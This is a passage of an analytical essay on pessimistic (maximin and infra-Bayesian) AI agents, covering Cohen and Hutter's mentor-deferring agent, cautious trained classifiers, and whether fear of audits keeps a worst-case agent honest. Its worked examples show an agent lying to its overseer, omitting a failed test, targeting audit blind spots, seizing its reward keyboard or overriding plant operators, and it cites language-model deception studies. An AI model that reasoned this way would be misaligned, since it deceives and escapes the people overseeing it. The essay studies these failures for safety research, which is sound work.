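### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the strongest formal argument that pessimism leads to caution. Their idealised agent plans for the worst of the hypotheses it finds plausible and can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or an existing policy that the designers trust.

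The agent starts with a list of world-models. Each one gives the probability of every next observation and reward, given the action taken and everything that has happened so far. The agent weights the models by a prior and revises the weights by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is an average of expected rewards that counts later ones for less. At each step the agent takes models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. Its pessimistic policy is

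π^β = argmax over π of min over ν in M^β of V_ν(π)

Here M^β is the set of models the agent has kept, and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π if model ν is true. Once a model is in the set, its weight no longer matters.

In a constructed example, four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A familiar method is worth 0.5 under all of them, and a new method is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 respectively.

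| β | Models kept | Worst value of the new method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First two | 0.8 | New method |
| 0.9 | First three | 0.6 | New method |
| 0.96 | All four | 0 | Familiar method |

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights. It calculates the value of following the mentor if both models are right, and defers if this exceeds the pessimistic value of its own best plan by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent's best plan has a pessimistic value of 0.5, and the sampled value of following the mentor is 0.9. The gap is 0.4, so the agent defers with probability 0.2. It also defers whenever its best plan has a pessimistic value of exactly 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

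This deference comes from a separate rule that the designers add, not from maximin. Under that rule, the agent evaluates its mentor using a random draw from its beliefs rather than the worst case. If it also evaluated the mentor by the worst case, it might never ask.

### What the theorems guarantee

With probability 1, the agent's own policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent keeps asking as long as the mentor might do much better. Each time, it sees the mentor's action and its result, so it eventually has no reason to undervalue the mentor's policy.

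The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example the deletion of a company's backups. With at least the following probability, the agent never makes E happen for the first time, though the mentor might when choosing on its behalf:

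1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The bound approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it, but E has to be simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect.

The proof uses a modified copy of the true model that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, evidence affects both models equally, so the copy's weight stays at c_E times the original's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy in its set, and any plan whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. Either some other plan is better, or every plan is worth 0 and the agent defers. This can fail only if misleading evidence lowers the true model's weight, and the copy's with it. The probability that the true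 model's weight ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value is at most that fraction (for example, at most one in ten for a fall to a tenth), which gives the bound.

The product c_E × w(μ) is the doctored copy's starting weight. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.001 and c_E is 0.1, the copy starts at 0.0001, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.999999. At a β of 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could make all the decisions at first. If that raised the true model's weight to 0.5, the copy's would rise to 0.05, and a β of 0.9995 would be enough for the 99% guarantee.

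No β below 1 gives a useful bound for every event. At a β of 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing about an event whose doctored copy weighs less than 0.01, and fewer than 100 models can weigh more than that because the weights add up to 1. An agent that treated everything unprecedented as fatal could not act, because every situation is new in some respect.

The protection also ends once an event has happened. If the mentor switches off the monitoring for maintenance and the rewards keep coming, the evidence refutes the model in which switching it off is fatal. Switching it off outside maintenance hours has still never happened, but that event is more complicated, so its doctored copy probably starts with less weight.

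The coin example reveals another gap, because the agent can respect precedent itself and still lead its mentor to break it. Suppose an observer is testing whether the choices come from a fair coin, and let E be the moment when the observer becomes 99% sure that they don't. E would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice, but under the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1, whatever β is. By the safety theorem, an agent with a high β probably doesn't make the choice that causes E. The mentor must therefore usually make it, by innocently flipping heads after the agent's own choices have brought the observer close to 99% certainty.

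Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own rewards. Suppose an operator types in the rewards at a keyboard, and the agent has two models of what they represent. The first equates reward with whatever anyone types, and the second with how satisfied the operators are. With made-up values, taking over the keyboard is worth 1 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.6 under both. A Bayesian agent that gave the first model a weight of 70% would value the takeover at 0.73 and attempt it. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would value it at 0.1 and go on working. Cohen and Hutter ask for more rigour before anyone relies on this reasoning, which holds only if the agent keeps the second model and honest work has a decent worst case.

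### A listed true world and a lowest reward

These results assume that the true world is on the agent's list. The doctored model is an edited copy of the true one, so a list without the true world may contain no model that both predicts ordinary life correctly and treats E as fatal. The long-run results also depend on every model in the agent's set eventually predicting the effects of the agent's actions correctly. This happens because models that keep disagreeing with the true one lose weight relative to it. Without the true model, different wrong models can have the most weight at different times, and the agent may keep making mistakes, like the forecaster in Gelb's example of coin flips that come in ever longer blocks.

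Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption harmless in principle by listing every world that a computer program could simulate, but no real agent could use that list. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) raises the same objection as Gelb to any list containing an exact description of the physical world.

Rewards must also be bounded. Because no reward is below 0, causing E is at least as bad as any other outcome under a model that predicts 0 forever afterward. If rewards could be negative, another model might predict a loss of 1,000 unless the agent caused E, and the agent might then cause E to avoid that loss. The upper limit matters for comparing the agent with the mentor, because when no reward exceeds 1 and later rewards count for less, a possible gain that keeps being postponed eventually becomes negligible. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the rewards the agent actually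 receives never fall below some small positive amount. The agent can then learn that it normally receives more than 0, so the zero condition arises only a finite number of times.

Even so, the results about matching the mentor and asking less often hold only in the limit. A single early mistake may be permanent in an arbitrary world, so nobody can put a general bound on the agent's regret.

In an online exchange with Cohen, Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism and Cohen's pessimistic agent as very different theories. On Kosoy's reading, Cohen's agent uses pessimism to avoid traps but assumes that one of its models is true, whereas infra-Bayesianism deals with non-realizable settings and has little to do with traps. Cohen agreed that the proofs for the pessimistic agent make this assumption but pointed out that the two agents choose actions in a similar way. Kosoy acknowledged that there might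 be some way to merge the theories.

The similarity is only partial, because Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the worst case across its hypotheses, while an infra-Bayesian agent takes it only within each law. Suppose the new procedure in the ten-round example is either worth 1 every round or a trap that ends all rewards. If these are separate laws and the good one has a weight of 60%, the infra-Bayesian agent values trying the new procedure at 0.6 × 10 = 6, against 5 for the familiar one. It therefore tries the new procedure, even though it assigns a 40% chance to the trap. Cohen and Hutter's agent with a β of 0.9 keeps both models, finds a worst case of 0 and rejects the new procedure. The infra-Bayesian agent would also reject it if one law covered both possibilities or if the trap had a weight above one half.

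### A default with a tolerable worst case

A maximin agent can be cautious only if it has an option whose worst case it knows is tolerable. In the first example, that option was the familiar procedure worth 0.5, and for Cohen and Hutter's agent it is deferring to the mentor. Without such an option, maximin can favour an untried action.

In another constructed example, an agent runs the cooling system of a chemical plant. It can keep the present setting or switch to an untested one, and outcomes are scored from 0 for an explosion to 1 for a perfect day.

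| Situation | Present setting | Untested setting | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of trouble | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 | Keep the present setting |
| A pressure reading that the agent cannot explain | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 | Switch |

The agent is bolder in the second situation than in the first, although it knows less and has learned nothing new about the untested setting. The strange reading may well come from a faulty gauge. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of an explosion at 1% would value the present setting at 0.495, and if it valued the untested one at 0.4, the middle of the range, it would change nothing. The maximin agent treats doing nothing as one more action with a worst case. When that worst case is terrible, it will take almost any action whose worst case is slightly better, possibly including overriding the people in charge.

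If the agent can call an operator who is certain to shut the plant down safely, an outcome worth 0.2, it does so. If the operator might be asleep, calling could be worth 0, so the agent switches to the untested setting instead. Similarly, the agent with the software change stopped asking once its supervisor's reply was uncertain.

Cohen and Hutter's zero condition covers only part of this problem, because it applies when every option has a worst case of exactly 0. The untested setting has a worst case of 0.1, so the agent may use it unless the comparison with the mentor happens to make it defer. If nobody has ever used the setting, a higher β can make the agent defer to its mentor, because a doctored model then lowers the setting's worst case to 0 as well.

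Once the agent defers, the mentor has to handle the danger. Suppose the plant will explode whatever anyone does. When the explosion is imminent, every option is worth 0 under the doctored model for that event, so the agent defers. The plant still explodes, which is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem guarantees only that the mentor will probably be in charge when such a disaster happens.

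### Degrees of pessimism

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a drawback of pessimism for agents that learn from a fixed set of records. A pessimistic agent makes fewer errors from overestimating its options but more from underestimating them. The paper's algorithms can be adjusted from fully naive to fully pessimistic.

Ngo's complaint about maximin was that it has no good dial of this kind. The closest thing Ngo could suggest was the Hurwicz criterion, which values an option at

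α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value)

With α at 1, the Hurwicz criterion is maximin, and with α at 0, the agent plans for the best case. A new procedure that could be worth anything from 0 to 1 has a value of 1 − α, so the agent prefers it to a sure 0.5 whenever α is below 0.5. Ngo calls the formula "very hacky" because it ignores everything between the extremes, which is what people care about. Suppose there are ten models. Under eight of them, option A is worth 0.9 and option B is worth 0.1. Both options are worth 0 under the ninth model and 1 under the tenth. The Hurwicz criterion gives A and B the same value at every α.

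Cohen and Hutter's β handles this example better. If the ninth and tenth models have weights of 1% each and the rest are equally likely, an agent with a β of 0.9 drops those two and values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. But using β requires a probability for every model, which an agent under Knightian uncertainty doesn't have. Values can also jump as β changes. In the table of four models, the new method's value drops from 0.6 to 0 when β reaches 0.95.

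Cohen and Hutter treat β roughly as a standard of proof. An agent that is 99% pessimistic should act on generalisations that its evidence makes more than 99% certain. They think people very often miss such patterns, so even a very pessimistic agent might do better than a human mentor.

Infra-Bayesianism lets the designer adjust the agent's caution more gradually, and on this point Ngo's complaint seems too strong. For example, the designer can give weight 1 − p to a law under which the new procedure is worth 0.8, and weight p to a law that leaves its value open. The new procedure is then worth 0.8 × (1 − p), and the agent prefers it to a sure 0.5 if p is below 0.375. But the theory doesn't determine what p should be.

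Designers have practical reasons to avoid full pessimism. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes Chris Gaskett's 2003 tests of a learning rule invented by Matthias Heger. The rule keeps an estimate of how well each action will turn out in each situation. It lowers the estimate when the outcome is worse than expected and never raises it, so one unlucky outcome counts against an action permanently. Gaskett tried the rule in a simulated world with a cliff and random events, and found that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

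Gaskett proposed a compromise that values the next situation at a blend of the best and worst actions available there. A parameter, also called β, sets the weight on the worst action. At a β of 0.5, the agent was still as pessimistic as under Heger's rule, but unlike the agent using that rule, it sometimes reached its goal. The effect is probably this strong because the blend applies again at every step. Over ten steps, the weight on choosing the best action each time is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

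Heger's rule is more pessimistic than maximising a lower expectation, because an agent following it plans for the worst luck even when it knows the odds. In one of Heger's examples, one plan brings 311 on average but could bring only 44, while another always brings 310, leaving aside a later reward that both share. Heger's rule selects the second plan. An agent that knew the odds and maximised its lower expectation would select the first, because its credal set would contain a single distribution. Gaskett's finding is therefore weaker evidence against infra-Bayesian agents, though pessimism can reduce their reward too, as it did in safe worlds for the agent that Aryal and colleagues built.

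### Caution in trained agents

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether a pessimistic learner becomes cautious without being told which actions are safe. In their first task, the agent identifies pictures of handwritten digits. It has ten actions, one for each digit, which earn 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. An eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and gets no feedback on its choices.

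The agent's uncertainty comes from 2,000 neural networks that predict rewards. Each starts from different random settings and trains on the same pictures in a different order, so their predictions tend to be similar for digits and to differ for anything unfamiliar. The method, called k-of-N, repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy against the average of the k that predict the lowest reward for it. When k equals N, the agent uses the average of all N networks drawn. The most pessimistic version in this task was 1-of-20.

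Suppose a share p of the networks predict a reward of 1 for some label and the rest predict 0. All 20 networks in a draw predict 1 with probability p²⁰, so a 1-of-20 agent values the label at p²⁰. Asking is worth 0.25, so this agent prefers the label only if p is above about 93%, while an agent that averages the predictions prefers it whenever p is above 25%.

In one version of the test, a single policy had to do well on the whole collection of pictures. In the other, the agent worked out its policy for each picture separately.

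| Pictures | How the 1-of-20 agent planned | How often it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | Either way | Under 2% |
| Clothing | Whole collection | 29% |
| Clothing | One picture at a time | 89% |
| Letters | One picture at a time | 68% |

Across the whole collection of letters, the versions of the method asked for help between 3% and 6% of the time, and the more pessimistic ones asked more often. Pessimism did little harm on the familiar digits, where every version labelled at least 96.9% correctly. An ordinary agent that relied on a single network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. When the 1-of-20 agent labelled a single letter as a digit, it was usually a letter that looks like one, such as o, s or z.

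The agent was less cautious when it planned for the whole collection of pictures, because the worst networks were then those with the worst predictions on average. A network that predicted a bad outcome for one shoe could predict a good outcome for the next. When the agent planned for a single picture, the method could find the networks with the worst predictions for that picture.

The agent also had to learn that asking for help was safe, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain in the 2021 preprint how this happens. Training tends to keep a network's weights small, and the reward for asking never varies, so each network learns to predict that same reward whatever the picture shows. The networks therefore all predict a reward of 0.25 for asking about a picture of a boot, although none was trained on an example of asking about one. That prediction happens to be correct here, but if asking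 about unfamiliar things had been dangerous, the agent would have asked just as readily.

When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, more pessimism no longer led to more requests for help. The networks had too little data to learn that asking brings a small but steady reward, so the agent had no default it could be sure of. With 10% of the digits, more pessimism again led to more requests, and the effect was even stronger than with all the digits.

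In another task, help was available only some of the time. The agent could see from a signal whether asking would bring a reward of 1/20 or a penalty of 11/9, equal to the largest penalty for a wrong answer. Higher digit labels also had higher stakes, with larger rewards when correct and larger penalties when wrong. The pessimistic agents asked much more often than the others when help was available and never when it wasn't. Without help, they tended to choose labels with lower stakes.

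The last task was a simple driving simulation. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, but in the test they appeared on it. The car received a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and a penalty of twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Agents without pessimism almost always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, because some of their networks had generalized the penalty for hitting obstacles beside the road to obstacles on it. Braking is a safe default in this simulation because a slow car loses only distance, but it might not be safe on a motorway, where another driver may be close behind.

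In all these tasks the agent was unsure only about rewards and knew exactly how its actions would change its situation. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the method to settings where an agent may never get an accurate estimate of the reward in a new situation. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave for future work the case where the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to. They expect it to be much harder, because a sound policy may then have to depend on everything that has happened so far.

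## Whether fear of being caught keeps a worst-case agent honest

Fear of getting caught makes a maximin agent admit a fault under some payoffs but not others. Getting caught is the worst thing that can happen to a liar, and a maximin agent plans for the worst, so this fear should outweigh anything it could gain by lying. But the agent admits a fault only if doing so has a tolerable worst case, as with asking for help, so the consequences of telling the truth matter as much as the consequences of lying.

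### Lying and the reasons not to

Here, a lie is any report meant to leave the overseer with a false belief. Most definitions in philosophy are narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* says that no definition of lying is universally accepted, and Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, notes that a lie is typically taken to be an explicit assertion that the speaker believes to be false. By that standard, an agent that failed one test out of ten and reported only the nine it passed has not lied. But its overseer would still believe that the work was sound, and that false belief could hurt her.

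For an agent that only maximises a number, "meant" here means that the agent chooses the report because the overseer's false belief would raise its payoff. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) applies a similar test to language models. Under that test, output is deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the system and would serve the system's instructions if a trusting reader acted on it.

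An agent that values honesty has a reason not to deceive its overseer even if nobody would ever find out. An agent that only fears punishment loses nothing by lying unless someone catches it, so it starts to lie once the threat is gone, although the two agents may file identical reports for years before then.

### An audit with unknown odds

Suppose an agent has found a fault in its own work. If it admits the fault, it gets 4. If it reports that all is well, it gets 10, unless an audit exposes the lie, in which case it gets −10. The agent knows only that the probability of exposure, p, is between 0.05 and 0.45. These numbers are invented for illustration. The lie is worth

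10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p

which is 9 at the bottom of the range and 1 at the top.

A Bayesian agent that sets p at the midpoint, 0.25, values the lie at 5 and tells it. A maximin agent values the lie at its worst case, which is only 1, and admits the fault. So the simple argument is right in this case, although the audits would catch a liar less than half the time even at the highest p.

When the chance of detection, p, is 0.3, the lie has an expected value of 4, the same as admitting the fault. A Bayesian agent admits the fault if its average estimate of p is above 0.3, and a maximin agent admits it if the highest value in its range is above 0.3. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar condition for AI systems that submit proposals with supporting reports. If misreporting gains V when it succeeds and loses L when an audit exposes it, it has no expected gain once p(V + L)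 reaches V, ignoring the effort of writing the reports. With V and L both at 10 and no reward for honesty, that requires a detection rate of 0.5. Giving the agent a reward of 4 for an admission lowers the required rate to 0.3, which may well take fewer resources than running more audits.

Only the top of the range affects a maximin agent's choice, so an overseer with a fixed budget can keep the agent honest by keeping it uncertain about p. If she truthfully announces that p is 0.25, the range shrinks to that value, the lie is worth 5, and the agent lies just as the Bayesian does. An agent that sees enough audits might work out the rate and lose this reason to be honest.

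The result also changes if the designer splits the uncertainty about p between two laws. With equal weights on a law that sets p at 0.05 and one that sets it at 0.45, an infra-Bayesian agent values lying at ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5, so it lies. The designer can deter it only with a single law that covers the whole range, or a prior that gives more weight to the law with the higher figure.

### When admitting the fault is dangerous too

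So far, admitting the fault has always paid 4. But the overseer might react badly, for instance by cancelling the project, which would leave the agent with −6. If she does this with probability q, an admission is worth

4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q

An agent that knows nothing about q has to plan for q = 1, which makes an admission worth −6. The lie is still worth at least 1, so the agent lies. Under its rule, lying is the cautious choice even if the overseer has never punished an admission, because the agent cannot rule out that she would.

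More generally, let G be the payoff of a successful lie and −L the payoff of an exposed one. Let H be the payoff of an admission that the overseer accepts and −K the payoff of one that she punishes. Write p̄ and q̄ for the highest values of p and q that the agent's law allows. Detection deters the lie only if the worst case of lying is below the worst case of telling the truth:

G − p̄(G + L) < H − q̄(H + K)

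With the payoffs of the example, this becomes p̄ > 0.3 + 0.5q̄.

| Highest chance of punishment for an admission | Worst case of admitting | Highest chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −6 | 0.8 |

Ambiguity can therefore make a maximin agent less honest than a Bayesian one. Suppose both agents know that p is 0.4, which makes the lie worth 2, but know only that q is between 0 and 0.3. A Bayesian agent that uses the midpoint of that range values an admission at 2.5, so it tells the truth. The maximin agent lies because an admission is worth only 1 in the worst case.

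An overseer could respond with heavier penalties. With p̄ at 0.45 and q̄ at 1, lying becomes the worse option once the penalty for exposure rises from 10 to more than about 25.6. She could also make admissions safer. If the agent were sure that she punishes fewer than 30% of them, the original audits and penalty would be enough to make lying the worse option, though this leaves open how quickly experience can bring q̄ down.

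Suppose instead that the agent values honesty, so any deception lowers its payoff by c, whether or not anyone notices. If admissions are safe, a c above 6 keeps it honest without any audits, because even a lie that is certain to succeed is then worth less than 4. If q could be anything and the audits are as before, c has to be above 7. So an agent with a fixed penalty for deception may still lie when the truth looks dangerous enough. To prevent this, the designer would have to remove lies from the agent's options.

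### What else the threat depends on

The possibility of an audit doesn't always keep a maximin agent honest. Suppose the agent has one law under which p is between 0.05 and 0.45 and another under which nobody ever checks. If the law with audits has weight w, the lie is worth w × 1 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10 − 9w. Where admissions are safe, the agent tells the truth only if w is above two thirds. At w = 0.5, the lie is worth 5.5, so the agent tells it. If all its laws keep p below 0.3, perhaps because the agent knows the audit system's blind spots, the threat of an audit has no effect on its choice.

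The agent can also look for a kind of deception that audits are worse at finding. Suppose a report that is accurate but leaves out the fault scores 7 if it works and −10 if an audit exposes it, and audits expose at most 10% of such reports. Its worst-case expected score is 7 − 17 × 0.1 = 5.3. This is higher than the 4 for admitting the fault and the 1 for lying outright, so the agent misleads the overseer without stating anything false. An overseer who checks only whether statements are true would push a maximin agent towards omissions.

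A penalty deters the agent only if it lowers the agent's own payoff. An agent that scores points solely for getting a dam built loses nothing if its overseer discovers the lie after the dam is finished. Delay also weakens a penalty. Suppose the agent gains 10 from the lie immediately and loses 20 if an inspection exposes it 20 months later. If the agent values each month's payoff 10% less than the previous month's, the loss shrinks to about 2.4. The lie then gains the agent about 7.6 overall, even if the inspection is certain to expose it.

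Penalties also can't be made arbitrarily severe, because infra-Bayesian theory usually assumes that losses are bounded. If an admission is sure to bring a shutdown worth −10 and an exposed lie brings the same shutdown, the agent lies whenever its chance of getting away with it is guaranteed to be above zero.

The simple argument also depends on an attentive overseer being the agent's worst case. But an overseer who is good at catching lies may also be good at catching accidents that would hurt the agent. Suppose the value of this protection to the agent rises steadily from 0 when p is 0.05 to 10 when p is 0.45.

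| Overseer | Lie | Admit the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive (p = 0.05) | 9 | 4 |
| Attentive (p = 0.45) | 1 + 10 = 11 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Worst case | 9 | 4 |

The agent's worst case is now the inattentive overseer, and lying to her gives it a better outcome than honesty does, so it lies, even though the audits and the penalty haven't changed. The agent chooses based on its worst total outcome, which may be one where nobody is watching.

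These examples also assume that the overseer cannot foresee the lie and that the agent does not decide at random whether to lie.

### Vague odds in tax and crime

Economists have worked on the same choice since 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled a taxpayer deciding how much income to hide. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) explain that the basic model assumes the taxpayer knows the exact audit rate and penalty, and so learns nothing from an audit. When the taxpayer is unsure of the rate, an audit can make them think another is more likely, and so lead them to report their income more accurately in later years.

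Real taxpayers do not know the rate. According to Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014), their guesses are often wrong by a factor of ten, and pessimistic guesses would fit the high compliance that tax authorities see. Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, suggest that unknown odds may also help explain the mixed results of field studies on crime and the probability of punishment.

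In theory, the effect of vagueness depends on the person's attitude to it. Someone who maximises expected value cares only about the average detection rate. *Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law* (Baker and Raskolnikov) finds that risk-neutral agents are indifferent to uncertainty about detection that comes from variation in enforcement resources. *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* (Snow and Warren, 2005) keeps the average audit probability fixed and spreads the taxpayer's beliefs more widely around it. A taxpayer who dislikes ambiguity then acts as if audits were more common than they are and hides less income, while one who likes ambiguity hides more. A maximin taxpayer is an extreme case of disliking ambiguity, and acts on the highest audit rate consistent with the evidence.

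Snow and Warren cite two experiments in which people faced a loss with a true probability of one in a thousand. In one, 75% of participants disliked ambiguity, 20% were neutral and 5% liked it. In the other, nearly two thirds disliked it, 30% were neutral and 9% liked it. Because a tax authority cannot tell which people have which attitude, Snow and Warren doubt that deliberate vagueness is good policy. An AI system's designer, who chooses the agent's attitude to ambiguity, has less reason to worry about this.

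Low audit rates and penalties are a harder problem for the idea that fear of being caught keeps a worst-case agent honest. In 2002 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited fewer than 0.6% of individual returns, and evaders who got caught paid between 1.2 and 1.75 times the tax they had evaded. If they always paid 1.75 times the tax and audits found all evasion, evasion would still break even only at an audit probability of 1/1.75, or about 57%. A maximin taxpayer who cared only about money would pay in full only if a probability that high were possible. It plainly isn't for taxpayers as a whole, but it might be for a particular return, because the IRS picks many returns with a secret formula.

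A maximin agent's honesty can depend on whether it plans its reports one at a time or all together. Suppose an agent has to report on 100 faults, with the payoffs of the audit example and safe admissions. It knows that the overseer will audit exactly 25 reports and catch any lie in them, but it doesn't know which 25. If it considers one report at a time, the worst case is that she audits that one, so a lie is worth −10 and the agent admits the fault. If it plans all 100 reports together, it knows she can't audit them all. Lying in every report guarantees 75 × 10 − 25 × 10 = 500, while admitting every fault guarantees 100 × 4 = 400, so the agent lies 100 times. If it told 25 lies or fewer, the worst case would be that she catches all of them, and lying guarantees more than complete honesty only if the agent tells at least 84 lies.

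The trained agents that asked for help with unfamiliar pictures were likewise more cautious when they planned for each picture separately. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses a complete policy, so it resembles the agent that plans all its reports together. The overseer could deter it from lying by rechecking every report as soon as she found one lie, since it would then lose 1,000 if it lied in all 100.

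### Experiments with fines

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested how 44 students in Jerusalem responded to vague odds. In each of 27 rounds, a student had 40 shekels (about $8) and could take 30 more at the risk of a fine. The researchers used the language of wrongdoing, describing the risk as one of "being caught". Matching rounds had the same average chance of detection and the same average fine, but differed in how precisely the students knew the chance and the fine. Each condition below covers 132 choices.

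| What the students knew | Times they took the money |
|---|---|
| Exact chance of detection, exact fine | 75 |
| A coin toss decided between two chances, exact fine | 60 |
| Two possible chances with unknown odds, exact fine | 52 |
| Two possible chances and two possible fines, all with unknown odds | 31 |

Vagueness about the odds of detection clearly deterred the students, but ambiguity explains only part of the result. A coin toss between a 5% and a 15% chance of detection equals a 10% chance overall, yet the coin toss alone reduced the count from 75 to 60. The further drop when the odds were unknown was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

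The students were also far more cautious than maximin requires. In 26 of the 27 rounds, taking the money had a positive expected gain even at the highest possible detection chance and fine. In the remaining round, a detection chance of up to 60% and a fine of up to 55 shekels made the expected fine as high as 33 shekels, against a gain of 30. A maximin agent that cared only about money would have refused only in that round, whereas the students refused 62% of the time. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a maximin agent would do, and if anything it overstates how well vague threats would deter one.

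*The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* describes an experiment on lying in a card game with vaguely stated fines. Participants who were averse to ambiguity lied less. Stating only the minimum fine reduced lying more than stating only the maximum, as maximin would predict, because a maximin agent told the maximum plans for that amount, whereas one told only the minimum has no upper limit to plan for.

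The best evidence on the danger of punishing honest people comes from *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012). In its experimental game, a player with €10 could steal €10 from another player. A thief who got caught kept the money but paid a €10 fine, and in some versions an innocent player could be fined the same amount. The players knew all the probabilities. In the first study, 48 students played every version.

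| Errors in punishment | Share who stole |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Half of thieves escape | 81.3% |
| Half of innocent players pay the fine | 86.5% |
| A quarter of each | 77.1% |

In a second study, with 144 students who each made one choice, 75.0% stole when half of thieves went unpunished, and 91.7% stole when half of innocent players were fined. Rizzolli and Stanca traced this gap to ordinary risk aversion. When they adjusted the players' starting money to equalize the expected benefit of stealing, they found no extra effect of wrongful punishment itself. Fining the innocent undermined deterrence about as much as letting the guilty go, because it reduced the payoff from not stealing.

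The standard theory predicts this. If a theft gains g, the fine is f, the guilty pay it with probability p and the innocent pay it with probability q, then a risk-neutral person is deterred when

f × (p − q) > g

A fine deters only to the extent that it falls on the guilty more often than on the innocent. A maximin agent uses the highest possible value of each probability, so a fine f deters it only if f × (p̄ − q̄) is greater than g, the gain from lying. Being vague about p, the chance that a lie is fined, helps the overseer by raising p̄, but being vague about q, the chance that an honest report is fined, raises q̄ and hurts her just as much. If the agent cannot rule out that she punishes every honest report as severely as an exposed lie, then q̄ is 1, p̄ − q̄ is zero or negative, and no fine is large enough. An overseer who wants to exploit ambiguity should therefore be vague about her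 audits but very clear about how she treats admissions.

### Language models and the risk of detection

Language models sometimes become more honest when the consequences of lying are plain. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models shown the expected payoff of each possible report overwhelmingly hid information under an audit rule that rewarded hiding it, and overwhelmingly told the truth under a rule whose audits did not depend on the report. When they had to work out the payoffs themselves, they told the truth much less often. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) varied how visible punishment was in a game. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was transparent and did so 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of the time when it was anonymous, but Qwen deceived about 21% of the time either way. Among the simulated sellers in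 *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), appeals to honesty did little. A warning that described the reputation penalty reduced fabrication to 48% and 43% in two models and left it at 81% and 72% in two others. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more once researchers removed their awareness of being tested. Detection rates also mattered during training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), where models trained with one of the two methods mostly learned to deceive when the lie detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. None of these models is a maximin agent, and the experiments did not test whether a model plans for the highest detection rate it considers possible.

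## Overseers who can predict what the agent will do

An overseer who can foresee misconduct doesn't have to catch it, because she can refuse to give the agent anything it would misuse. Infra-Bayesian agents seem well prepared for such an overseer because they already plan against Murphy, who knows their whole policy in advance, including anything they intend to do years later when everyone trusts them. With some overseers, an infra-Bayesian agent will act as if someone were always watching, and it will gain nothing by behaving well now and defecting later. But this depends on how the overseer responds to the agent's policy, and Murphy's knowledge of the policy isn't enough to ensure it.

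### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example of a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor, Omega, has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would one-box.

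Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000. Players who follow this advice leave with $1,000, while those who take only one box leave with $1 million. Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about what the boxes contain and recommends taking one, but it gives bad advice in other problems.

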